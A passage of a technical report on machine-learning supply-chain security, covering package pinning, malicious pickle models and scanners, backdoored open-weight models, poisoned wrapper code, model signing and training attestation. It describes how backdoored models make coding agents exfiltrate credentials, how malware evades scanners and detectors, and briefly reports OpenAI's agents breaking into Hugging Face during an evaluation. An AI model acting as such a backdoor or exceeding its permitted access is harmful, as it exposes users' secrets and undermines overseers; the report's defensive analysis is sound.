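| Short-lived publishing credentials | The LiteLLM uploads; perhaps the Lightning uploads | Torchtriton, which the attacker published from his own account |
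| Blocked outbound traffic | Theft from machines with no route to the internet | Theft through GitHub where the firewall allows it |
| An isolated scanner | The theft of LiteLLM's publishing token | Malware in packages the product itself uses |

The first control requires a lock file that records the hash of every package, including indirect dependencies such as the copy of Lightning that Intercom's developer installed. Pip then refuses any file that doesn't match. A list of package versions is not enough, because projects can add new files to an existing release, and the same version number may later install different code. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, but files can still be added before then. PyPI warns that pip's popular `freeze` command records only names and versions.

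Pinning delays the decision to trust a new version until someone updates the lock file. A developer who updated it at noon on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM release, and every later hash check would have passed. Lock file updates should therefore go through review like any other change to training code.

Build actions also need to be pinned, and to a commit hash rather than a tag, because an attacker can move a tag to different code. Aqua Security considers this the only reliable protection. Aqua gives inconsistent explanations for why the attackers left one tag alone. In one place it credits GitHub's immutable releases, a feature that locks a published version, and in another it says the tag already pointed to the code from which the attackers had built their forgeries. It also found "Immutable" badges beside poisoned tags, perhaps because the attackers had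 locked the releases after changing them.

Even pinning an action to a commit hash may not pin everything it runs. According to the copy of Trivy's advisory in Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy*, users of the main action were unaffected if they had pinned a safe commit from after 9 April 2025. Earlier versions are probably excluded because they fetched the second action by a movable tag. A team should check what a pinned action downloads when it runs.

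Waiting before installing a new release works only if someone finds the malware during the wait. PyPI suggests three days, and the installers pip and uv can both enforce the rule. LiteLLM's malicious versions were available for two and a half hours before quarantine, and those of Telnyx, a communications package that the attackers hit on 27 March, for under four. Willison calls waiting his best guess at a defence but notes that it relies on other people spotting the attack. If everyone waited, fewer people would run into malware by accident, as FutureSearch did, but security companies could still find it because they scan new uploads without installing them in real systems. The false torchtriton stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would not have protected people who installed it in roughly the last two.

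Waiting to install new versions also delays fixes for known vulnerabilities. Popular update tools such as Dependabot skip the waiting period for security fixes, so a team has to decide whether it trusts these tools to distinguish real fixes from false ones. A rule based on a version's age would not have helped with the moved Trivy tags, because the tags were old and only the code they pointed to was new.

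A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it uses. It protects the company only if staff approve each version before adding it. Many mirrors automatically fetch any requested package from PyPI and keep a copy. Such a mirror would have delivered the malicious LiteLLM version and might have continued to deliver it after PyPI's quarantine. To prevent a repeat of the torchtriton attack, the mirror must also never fetch a package from the public registry if the company uses that package's name internally.

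Short-lived credentials would have hindered the attackers at LiteLLM because days could pass between the theft and the upload, and a stolen credential would have expired by then. With PyPI's Trusted Publishing, a project registers the build workflow that may publish its releases, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token each time it runs. Lightning's developers already published another package, torchmetrics, this way, but they still used a permanent token for the lightning package. Trusted Publishing also allows a release to carry an attestation of how it was built, which a later section covers. However, if the scanner runs in the same job as the publishing step, malware in the scanner may be able to steal the new token and use it immediately.

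For that reason, LiteLLM decided to run its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four separate environments. A scanner in its own environment gets a read-only copy of the code and no publishing credentials. With this setup, a malicious Trivy could have stolen little more than LiteLLM's source code, which is public.

Blocking outbound traffic is easier on a training cluster than on a build machine, because a cluster can receive its packages and data in advance and then run without an internet connection. Without a connection, the Lightning malware could not have downloaded Bun, and its main script would not have run unless Bun was already installed. A build machine usually needs access to GitHub, which both the Trivy and the Lightning malware could use to send out stolen data. Trivy's script first tried a misspelled version of Aqua's web address, and if that failed,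 it could create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the encrypted data there. Many firewalls also allow DNS queries, the lookups that turn web names into network addresses, and the torchtriton malware hid stolen data in them.

### What dependency scanners can find

A dependency scanner such as Trivy lists the packages in a project and compares their names and versions with databases of known problems. It is good at finding old packages with published flaws, but it can't detect a malicious release in its first hours because no database has an entry for it yet.

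The entry may also be late or wrong. PyTorch Lightning is published as two packages, lightning and pytorch-lightning, and according to Costa the attackers compromised only the first. GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026) reproduces a record made on the day of the attack, which lists the right package and both malicious versions. OSV's record of the maintainers' advisory dates from 29 June, two months later, and lists only pytorch-lightning version 2.6.3. A scanner that relied on the OSV record would not flag a machine with the malicious lightning package. Scanners should therefore use several databases, and after an attack like this a team should also search its machines for the malicious files, using the hashes SafeDep published.

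A scanner is also one more outside program with access to the build. Removing it would leave known flaws undetected, which is probably the greater danger for most teams. If a team pins the scanner's version, someone has to update it by hand. However, the list of known vulnerabilities is usually a separate download, so an older scanner can still use the latest data.

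## Malicious model files on Hugging Face and the scanners that look for them

A downloaded model can be as dangerous as a downloaded software package, because some model files run code when a program opens them. IBM's testers took over machines by replacing stored models with such files. They needed a stolen key, but an attacker without one can upload a malicious model to a public registry and wait for someone to download it. Hugging Face, the largest of these registries, hosts more than 2.5 million models, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026).

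### How opening a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving an object from a program's memory, such as a trained model, and rebuilding it later. The file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding the object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, explain how a small interpreter inside Python carries them out:

1. Some instructions create simple values, such as numbers and text, and put them on a stack, a temporary pile of working values.
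2. Others give the name of a Python function or class. The interpreter imports it and puts it on the stack too.
3. A further instruction calls that function with values from the stack and puts the result back.
4. When the instructions run out, the program receives whatever is on top of the stack as the finished object.

Legitimate model files use all four steps, because rebuilding a complicated object often requires a function from the library that created it. But a pickle file can name almost any function on the machine, including one that passes commands to the operating system. An attacker's command runs while the model is loading, before the model receives any input. The remaining instructions can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. On a training machine, the command has as much access as the Lightning malware did.

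Programmers have known about this danger since at least 2011. Hugging Face released an alternative, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with metadata, such as the name and shape of each array of weights, followed by the numbers. The loading program reads the metadata and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't include a command for the loading program to run. Independent auditors have examined the format and consider it secure. A bug in a loading program could still create a vulnerability, as with any file format.

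TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX (a format for moving models between libraries) fall in between. They allow some operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, though Kellas and colleagues know of no real attack that has used them.

### How much of the Hub still uses pickle

At ten points over about two years, Kellas and colleagues recorded the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 16,661 such repositories in March 2025, about 45% contained a pickle file and 21% offered the model only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. People downloaded the pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month, and that number was rising.

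Repositories with both a pickle and a safetensors copy had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads. These downloads are weaker evidence of pickle use, because the figures don't show which copy people opened. But developers often leave the old pickle file in the repository after converting a model, and a program that specifies its filename will still open it.

### What the malicious uploads did

A scan of about 760,000 Hugging Face models with the detector MalHug found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 8,400. Another detector, ModelTracer, found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The two scans used different samples and methods, so the difference in rates does not show a trend. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of malicious uploads grew fivefold in a year.

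Nearly all the malicious models used pickle. Some collected details about the victim's machine and some stole credentials. Others opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can run commands. In a pipeline, a reverse shell is probably the worst of these, since it lets an attacker explore the system and decide what to alter.

These numbers count files, and some of the dangerous files on the Hub are researchers' tests. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded one to a repository called "dont_download_this". A scan may well flag such a file, but the file is not evidence of a criminal attack. MalHug could detect only what it was designed to recognise, so 91 is a minimum for the models it examined.

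### How scanners decide

The simplest scanners, such as PickleScan and ModelScan, read a pickle file's instructions without running them and check the functions it would import against a list of forbidden ones. They catch obvious calls to the operating system, but Python has a huge number of functions, and many of them can run code indirectly. Attackers therefore keep finding functions that the list doesn't yet include.

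A list of permitted functions avoids that problem by rejecting any function not on it. PyTorch's "weights-only" loader applies such a list while it opens a file, and it has been the default since version 2.6. However, it also rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would refuse. Those 219 repositories had about 80 million downloads in a month.

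Users and library developers respond by switching the protection off. A model called ner-english-fast, which finds names in English text and has over a million downloads, needs functions from the flair library that are not on PyTorch's list. Flair's loading function therefore disables the weights-only loader. Hugging Face's scanner also flags the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues read the file's instructions and flair's source code and concluded that the model was harmless, but few users would do that work.

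A third approach is to load the model in a sealed environment and watch what it does. ModelTracer records the requests the loading program makes to the operating system, such as to start another program, and flags the dangerous ones. It doesn't depend on the names in the file, so disguising a function doesn't help an attacker much. But it is slower, and it detects only what happens during the test, so malware can evade it by checking for a test environment and doing nothing if it finds one.

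Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce the number of harmless models that a list of permitted functions rejects. It reads the source code of the library that made a model and permits only the functions that a harmless model from that library could need. PickleBall loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models, blocked all 84 malicious ones, and added about 2.6% to the loading time. An attacker could still try to do harm by combining permitted functions, and the tool works only if the library that made the model is known.

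### How often scanners are wrong

In a July 2026 preprint, Pradhan and colleagues measured how often five tools missed malicious models and how often they flagged harmless ones. They ran the tools on 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 malicious ones, which they made by adding malicious instructions to harmless models in three ways, with 1,000 models for each.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
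|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Permitted functions, plus analysis of how data moves through the file | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch weights-only loader | Permitted functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 2,681 | 0 |

The zeros in the top two rows look worse than they should because Pradhan and colleagues designed these attacks to get past scanners. The results do not show how the tools handle ordinary malware. Each attack also required the victim to install an extra package or download a companion file. In one of the three, the attacker supplied the package, which could have compromised the victim even without a malicious model.

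The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers used only harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and PickleScan and ModelScan are open versions of two of those scanners, so they were unlikely to raise many alarms on this set. The set is a fairer test of the other tools.

The weights-only loader stopped every model made with two of the methods but only 39 of the 1,000 made with the third. In the third method, the attacker's package changed what a permitted function did on the victim's machine. A list of permitted names protects the user only if the code behind each name is unchanged. The other two methods work only if the user turns off the loader's protection, which the instructions for some legitimate models also require.

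Some tools also missed older attacks. Of 57 models built with a technique other researchers had already published, PickleScan caught 7, ModelScan none and ModelTracer 45. The weights-only loader and Fickling caught all 57.

Hugging Face runs five scanners on uploaded models, including general antivirus software. To test them, Pradhan and colleagues uploaded a few examples of their attacks. One scanner marked two of the three attack methods as suspicious, and none flagged the third. ModelScope, a Chinese model registry, and GitHub had no scanner for models.

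False alarms are a bigger problem for a large registry than they appear from the table, because malicious models are so rare. At the rate MalHug found, about 120 in a million models would be malicious. A tool with the weights-only loader's false-positive rate of 1.8% would raise about 18,000 false alarms on those million models. Even if it caught all 120, fewer than one warning in 150 would be genuine. Fickling would flag about 945,000 harmless models. A registry can't investigate that many, and its users would soon ignore the warnings. A company that downloads a dozen models a year can tolerate the false alarms from a much stricter tool.

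### Backdoors in the weights

All these tools look for code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malware in a model file, which ordinary security tools can look for, from a backdoor that the model learned during training. A learned backdoor consists of weights, like the rest of the model, so a safetensors file can contain one and a file scanner can't detect it.

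On 6 October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published a demonstration in which researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, with 125 poisoned examples so that a trigger phrase made it request a command that downloaded a script. The script looked for login keys and for the settings files where developers often keep passwords. The researchers connected the model to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which carries out a model's requests on the user's machine. In a full test, the agent sent dummy credentials to the researchers' server.

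Caimito Agile Life's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) reports that the model requested the malicious command for all 50 prompts with the trigger and behaved normally for all 50 without it. The computing cost less than $50. Because the test used only 50 clean prompts, it can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that the model misfires on up to about 6% of ordinary requests. A developer who used the model every day might notice something odd if it misfired that often.

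Codex normally uses OpenAI's own models, which the test did not cover. The theft also required permission to run the command and to send data off the machine. Caimito Agile Life points out that the demonstration doesn't show which of Codex's permission settings would have blocked the theft.

Other researchers have found the same thing with different models and goals:

- Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer, needed ten poisoned examples and about an hour to make a model write code with a serious security flaw, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.
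- Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, planted a backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs.
- Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a model that tries to steal credentials when someone asks it to summarise the day's meetings. Like the director's name in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's film-review experiment, this is something an ordinary user might type by chance.

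The small number of examples is unsurprising given Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments. These are all demonstrations by researchers, and none is evidence that criminals have distributed such a model.

ProjectDiscovery's article was about "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited so that they no longer refuse requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. They suit an attacker well because many of the uploaders are strangers, and because users expect the weights to differ from the original publisher's, so a mismatched hash would not worry them.

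### Altered templates and wrapper code

A model repository usually contains more than weights. It may also include settings files, a template that formats the user's message for the model, and wrapper code that prepares inputs and cleans up outputs. An attacker who changes these files can alter what users see without modifying the weights.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tried this with fifteen language and vision-language models. They hid a marker in the wrapper code and put two hashes in a settings file. When the program ran, the wrapper recomputed both hashes, one from the marker and a secret key and the other from its own text. If both matched the stored hashes, the wrapper altered the model's answer, for example by adding text at the start. Otherwise it passed the answer through unchanged.

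In simpler versions, anyone could find the trigger by reading the wrapper or the settings file. In the split version, someone who reads only the settings sees two meaningless strings, and a scanner that checks each file separately may find nothing wrong with either. The split version's output was the same across models because the change happened after the model had finished answering.

The attack's practical weakness is that the secret key is in neither file, so someone must supply it on the machine that runs the model. That is easy for an insider who operates the service but much harder for a stranger who has only uploaded a repository. A careful reviewer would also ask why code for formatting answers computes hashes of itself. Arif and colleagues propose a small program that checks the wrapper against an approved version and records what the wrapper did to each answer. This would detect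 changes made after approval, but someone still has to read the wrapper before approving it.

A team that downloads a model should record a hash of every file in the model's repository, including the small text files. The weights-only loader doesn't protect against malicious wrapper code, because Python runs that code separately.

### Searching the weights for backdoors

In 2019 the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced TrojAI, a programme to find out whether anyone could detect a backdoor in a finished model. Its researchers built large collections of models, some with backdoors, and challenged outside teams to identify which ones had them. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) summarises the final findings, which IARPA published in January 2026.

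The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast because it doesn't run the model on many inputs, but it became less effective as models grew larger and more complex. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly to search for an input that sets off hidden behaviour. It worked better in the later, larger rounds but needed far more computing power.

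Inversion is harder for language models than for image classifiers because text changes in whole words, whereas a program can adjust a pixel's brightness in small steps and follow the improvement. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a machine testing 1,000 a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. A useful method therefore has to use information from inside the model to narrow the search. IARPA's report concludes that for the largest models, the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

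Detectors also find weaknesses that nobody planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. IARPA calls such shortcuts natural Trojans. Finding one doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. The programme also found that methods for one type of model often fail on another, and that the problem of removing a known trigger without damaging the model is still unsolved.

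The backdoor in ProjectDiscovery's model was hard to remove. In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb reports that the researchers trained only about 43 million parameters, 0.6% of the model, and that the backdoor was concentrated in some of the later layers. Zeroing those layers only reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 77%.

Microsoft's February 2026 research looks for signs of a backdoor in how a language model processes text. *Sleeper agents*, an account of an attempt to repeat the work on another model, lists three signals. One is attention, the measure of how strongly the model connects each word to earlier ones, which forms an unusual pattern around a trigger. Another is a sharp change in the output. The third is a collapse in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next word:

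H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word. If eight words are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If one of them has a 99% probability and the other seven split the rest evenly, H falls to about 0.1 bits. A trigger that always produces the same command would make H drop suddenly, because one word at each step would get nearly all the probability.

Microsoft's method should work well on backdoors like ProjectDiscovery's, where the malicious output is fixed. It is probably less effective against a model that writes insecure code, because that output would vary as much as normal code does. Microsoft's researchers used seven models with between 270 million and 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The method requires access to the weights, which users of open-weight models have. An attacker who knows the signals it looks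 for might train a backdoor that avoids them, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did with earlier detectors.

### Hugging Face after the July 2026 breach

Users who don't check files themselves rely on the registry to deliver what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* describes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The agents got in through a component that processes data on Hugging Face's servers. One of their two routes was a flaw in the handling of HDF5 files, a common format for scientific data and some models. A service that opens other people's files to inspect or convert them needs the isolation that LiteLLM should have given the Trivy scanner.

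Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that it found no unauthorised commits, packages or container images, and no database writes from the machines it examined.

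That is reassuring, but it depends on which logs and machines the company examined. It also doesn't show that the intruders never had permission to make unauthorised changes. Anyone who recorded a model's hashes before 9 July can download the model again and compare the hashes, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. The researchers who recorded the snapshot hashes of their Olmo checkpoints could do this for the versions they used.

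### An acceptance check for a downloaded model

Suppose a team wants to build a coding assistant on a 7-billion-parameter model that an unfamiliar account published as an improved version of Qwen. The team plans to fine-tune the model on private code and let the assistant run commands.

Someone first downloads one exact version of the model, identified by its commit hash, to a machine with no credentials and no access to the training cluster, and records a hash of every file before opening any. These hashes will show whether a file changes later, but not whether the publisher was honest. A publisher's signature, which the next section covers, could show who released the files.

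Next, the team checks the file format. If the weights are in safetensors, the team deletes any pickle copy so that no program opens it by mistake. If there is only a pickle file, the team can ask the publisher for a safetensors version or convert the file on a disposable machine. Converting the pickle file requires opening it, which will run any malicious code inside, so the team should wipe the machine afterwards. The converted file can't run code, but it will still contain any backdoor in the weights.

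The team then scans the whole repository. For a single model, it can use a strict tool such as Fickling and investigate every warning. A reviewer reads the wrapper code, templates and settings, and treats an instruction to install an extra package or switch off the weights-only loader as a reason to stop. Pradhan and colleagues found a file listing extra packages in only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, so this rule would seldom block a model of that kind. A clean result means the tools and the reviewer found nothing they recognised as malicious code.

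The first load takes place on a machine that has no network connection and contains fake passwords and login keys that no legitimate program needs. Monitoring software records which files the process opens and whether it starts other programs or tries to connect to anything. An attempt to read the fake keys would be strong evidence of malware. Malware might wait for a later date or a real network before acting, so a first load with no suspicious activity doesn't rule it out.

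After that, the team copies the approved files to read-only internal storage, and its loading software compares them with the recorded hashes each time it loads them. This catches a swapped file but not a backdoor that was there from the start.

Behavioural tests come last because they take the most work. The team gives the model and the original Qwen the same few thousand tasks, including some in which an agent has access to fake secrets, and examines the cases where only the new model requests an unusual command or writes insecure code. The tasks should include everyday phrases from the team's own work, which might set off a trigger like the one Chaos Labs used. If the team has the expertise, it can also run a trigger search such as Microsoft's. These methods are unlikely to find a rare trigger phrase that only the attacker knows, and the later fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor.

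The team could avoid much of this work by downloading the original model from its publisher and making the improvements itself. It would then have to trust only the publisher. If it accepts the stranger's model, the assistant should run without real credentials and with outbound connections blocked by default. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor could still have requested its command under those restrictions, but there would have been no real keys to steal and no way to send data out.

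## Signed models and attested training runs

Suppose a dataset has four files, each with a recording of a passing vehicle and a label such as "car" or "truck". A program hashes each file. It joins the hashes of files 1 and 2 and hashes the result, does the same for files 3 and 4, and then hashes those two results together. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the final hash, the root, represents the whole dataset. An intruder then changes the label in file 3 from "truck" to "car". The hashes below have four characters for illustration, but a real SHA-256 hash has 64.

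| What the program hashes | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 (car) | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| File 2 (tram) | b217 | b217 |
| File 3 (truck, then car) | 7c40 | e95d |
| File 4 (bus) | 05ee | 05ee |
| Hashes of files 1 and 2 | a6d1 | a6d1 |
| Hashes of files 3 and 4 | 48bb | 1f73 |
| Root | d20c | 96a8 |

A training program that has the original root can recompute the tree, find that the roots differ and stop before training begins. If the team also kept the other hashes, it can trace the change to file 3.

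A single hash of the whole dataset would also reveal the change, but with a tree, a program can check one file without reading the others. To check file 3, it needs only that file, the hash of file 4, the joint hash of files 1 and 2, and the root. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the list. For the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's deduplication, checking one document would take 34 hashes. Checking files individually is useful in training because the program reads small batches in random order. Stokes and colleagues propose checking a dataset once before training starts, or continuously if the data arrive as a stream. If the program checks the dataset only at the start, an intruder can still alter a file after the check and before the program reads it.

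The vehicle example comes from an experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025). Dahme relabelled 48 trucks as cars in a set of about 9,600 street recordings from Melbourne, then trained a small neural network on the result. Over three runs, the network mistook an average of 95.7% of the trucks in its test set for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by at most about 2.7 percentage points. Oddly, accuracy didn't fall at all, perhaps because the clean network was already mistaking many trucks for something other than cars. The 48 relabelled recordings were only 0.5% of the dataset, but they were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was less subtle than the 0.5% figure suggests.

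Dahme's program builds a Merkle tree over the labels and recordings and stops before training if the labels have changed. Measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle would also have exposed the attack, but only after training.

### Tying the hash to an identity

If the data team signs the root, an intruder can't simply rebuild the tree and replace the stored root. But the training program needs to know which public key belongs to the data team, and someone has to vouch for that.

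Companies have traditionally used certificates, files in which a trusted authority confirms that a key belongs to a person or organisation. The owner must protect the private key for as long as it is valid, because a thief could use it to sign anything. For open models, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend Sigstore, a free public service that avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. The key expires soon after signing, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log.

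Sigstore reduces the risk from stolen keys, but an attacker who takes over a signer's account can still sign models under that person's name, much as the LiteLLM attackers published with a stolen token. The public log would record the false signature, but the account's owner would have to check the log to notice it.

### What a model signature covers

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program lists every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), with a hash of each. It then signs the list and saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the format works with any type of model.

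Signing the list as a whole prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights from one version with genuine settings from another. It also protects the small text files in a repository, such as the wrapper code that Arif and colleagues used for their attack.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes what the user's software should then check:

1. The signature is valid, and it comes from a signer the user's organisation has decided to trust.
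2. The hash of every file the user needs matches the signed list.
3. Any other signed claims about the model satisfy the organisation's rules. The rules can also cover things outside the signature, such as a ban on pickle files.

Checking the signer's identity is essential because anyone can sign a model with their own account. IBM has users of its Granite models specify the exact IBM address and login service they expect in the signature. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the model, its signature and the certificate used to check the signature from the same NVIDIA service. An intruder who controlled that service could replace all three. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or got it some other way, would notice the switch.

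### Who signs models

A few large publishers have begun signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced in October that the company had signed all the Command models it hosts on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, automatically signed each uploaded model under the uploader's account. Automatic signing could greatly increase adoption. Hugging Face already let people sign uploads with GPG, an older tool, but Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did so, probably because they had to manage their own keys and signing slowed down uploads.

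These signatures may come from a publisher that didn't train the model. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published that copy, but users have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right weights from Meta.

Signing a model eliminates the risk of a distributor altering it only if the producer signs the model before uploading it and the distributor can't sign on the producer's behalf. The Coalition for Secure AI claims that signing completely eliminates this risk, but in the Kaggle trial the platform produced the signature, so an intruder in control of the platform could alter a model and then sign it in the uploader's name.

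### Recording how a model was made

A signature on a list of files shows who signed the list but not how the files were made. A developer can record that with in-toto, an open format for attestations. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which is a claim about those files. A PyPI release can carry a similar attestation, which links a package to the repository and workflow that built it.

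Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of security standards with increasingly strict levels, and it includes a predicate for provenance. The table lists fields from a draft of SLSA version 1 in its first column and shows how they could describe a fine-tuning run.

| Field | Ordinary software | A fine-tuning run |
|---|---|---|
| Build type | Compiling a program | Supervised fine-tuning |
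| External parameters | Options for the build | Training settings and random seed |
| Resolved dependencies | Source code and libraries | Base checkpoint, dataset root, training code and container |
| Builder | The build service | The training service |
| Metadata | Start and finish times | Start and finish times |
| By-products | Build logs | Training logs |

A verifier can use the dependencies' hashes to connect one step to the next. The dataset root in the fine-tuning record should match the output of the data-cleaning record, and the base checkpoint's hash should match the output of pre-training. If two hashes don't match, someone has introduced a file without recording where it came from. Anyone who compresses or fine-tunes a model changes its weights, so they need to sign the new version and record the original's hash.

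A team could also use the records to find every run that used a malicious loss function, but the records are reliable only if the program that writes them is. At SLSA's higher levels, that program must run in an environment that the person who starts the job does not control. Without that separation, an attestation would probably not have revealed the sabotage that ByteDance's staff described. Someone with administrator rights could edit PyTorch after the container started, and the record would still contain the hash of the approved container.

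### Google's internal system

SLSA grew out of Binary Authorization for Borg, a system Google built for its own software. Borg runs programs on Google's production machines, and the authorisation system ensures it runs only approved ones. Google wanted to prevent any employee, or an intruder using an employee's computer, from changing production code alone. Before a program can run, several people must approve its code, and a protected build service must build it and sign a record of the source code. Similar rules protect the settings of each job.

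Google was still extending this to models when Chaudhuri and colleagues described it in April 2024. The company was beginning to sign records that linked each model to the service account (an account for a program, not a person) that trained it. The check would then fail if an insider overwrote the weights. The data records were weaker because they identified a model's datasets but did not show whether anyone had tampered with them. Training was also hard to isolate as strictly as SLSA's higher levels require, because the runs are long and need a lot of hardware.

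Google considered three ways to collect the records:

- The software that loads data and saves checkpoints can record every file it handles. This misses programs that read or write files some other way.
- A team can reconstruct the record from storage logs. The logs cover every file, but it is often difficult to work out which dataset or model an entry refers to.
- An isolated environment can block any file that the job did not declare in advance. This gives the most complete record, but everyone has to run their jobs there.

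A record of the training data that contains only the dataset's name is small, but it can't be used to detect a changed label. Covering every example, as a Merkle tree does, takes more work but makes it possible to check whether a particular document was in the training set.

### Checking the evidence at a handover point

A file's attestation prevents an attack only if someone checks it before using the file. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automated gate that checks each artifact before it enters training, fine-tuning or deployment.

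The gate checks for two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data and how the developer sampled it, the code, the packages, the main training settings, the hardware, and the run's logs and output. Release claims cover the model's identity and file format, any custom code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access. The producer signs the claims and ties them to the artifact's hash, so an attacker can't attach a good record to a different file.

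The gate first checks the file format and does not load anything unsafely. It verifies any signatures and attestations and scans the packages and model files for malicious code. If the organisation has a tool that watches a model while it loads, the gate can also use that tool's results. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned checkpoint from a public hub, in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists fixes, such as a safe file format or a signature. If the model then attempts to start other programs or connect to the internet during a test load, the gate blocks it.

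Most of the parts exist, including in-toto, Sigstore and the scanners, but the gate that would combine them is still a proposal. The paper contains no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a re-creation of the 2022 torchtriton attack, on malicious models that MalHug found on Hugging Face, and on backdoored checkpoints. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms and how often people make exceptions to the rules.

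The proposed measure of coverage is the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined every unsigned file could score well without recognising any attack. Few models on public hubs are likely to have full training records, so a strict gate would probably quarantine most of them, and staff would have to review each one. If they started approving models routinely to clear the queue, the gate would offer little protection. The number of exceptions may therefore be the most informative result.

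### Proofs that do not rely on the trainer's word

Someone who controls the training service can sign a false attestation that records a clean run after carrying out a different one. Researchers have proposed several ways to prove what happened during training.

In proof of learning, the trainer saves evidence throughout the run, such as intermediate checkpoints, and a verifier can repeat some of the steps to check that they lead from one checkpoint to the next. Honest reruns differ slightly because of rounding, so the verifier has to accept an approximate match, and some tampering might fit within that margin. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that a trainer might also log only part of the run or choose favourable checkpoints.

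Trusted hardware relies on a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a statement identifying the code loaded there, and even the machine's administrator should not be able to alter that code unnoticed. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Akgül and colleagues point out that this hardware alone is not enough to establish which data the trainer used or whether each update followed the declared rules.

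One method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone check a calculation without seeing its private inputs. The trainer starts from a public model and commits in advance to a set of training rules and to a dataset, using a Merkle tree or a similar structure for the dataset. For each update, the software turns the arithmetic into equations and produces a proof that the new weights satisfy them. It then combines the proofs for all the steps into one. The proof also covers how the program chose its batches and how much it used of each data source, so it would expose a secret change to the sampling recipe.

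The method works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 8 trains 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

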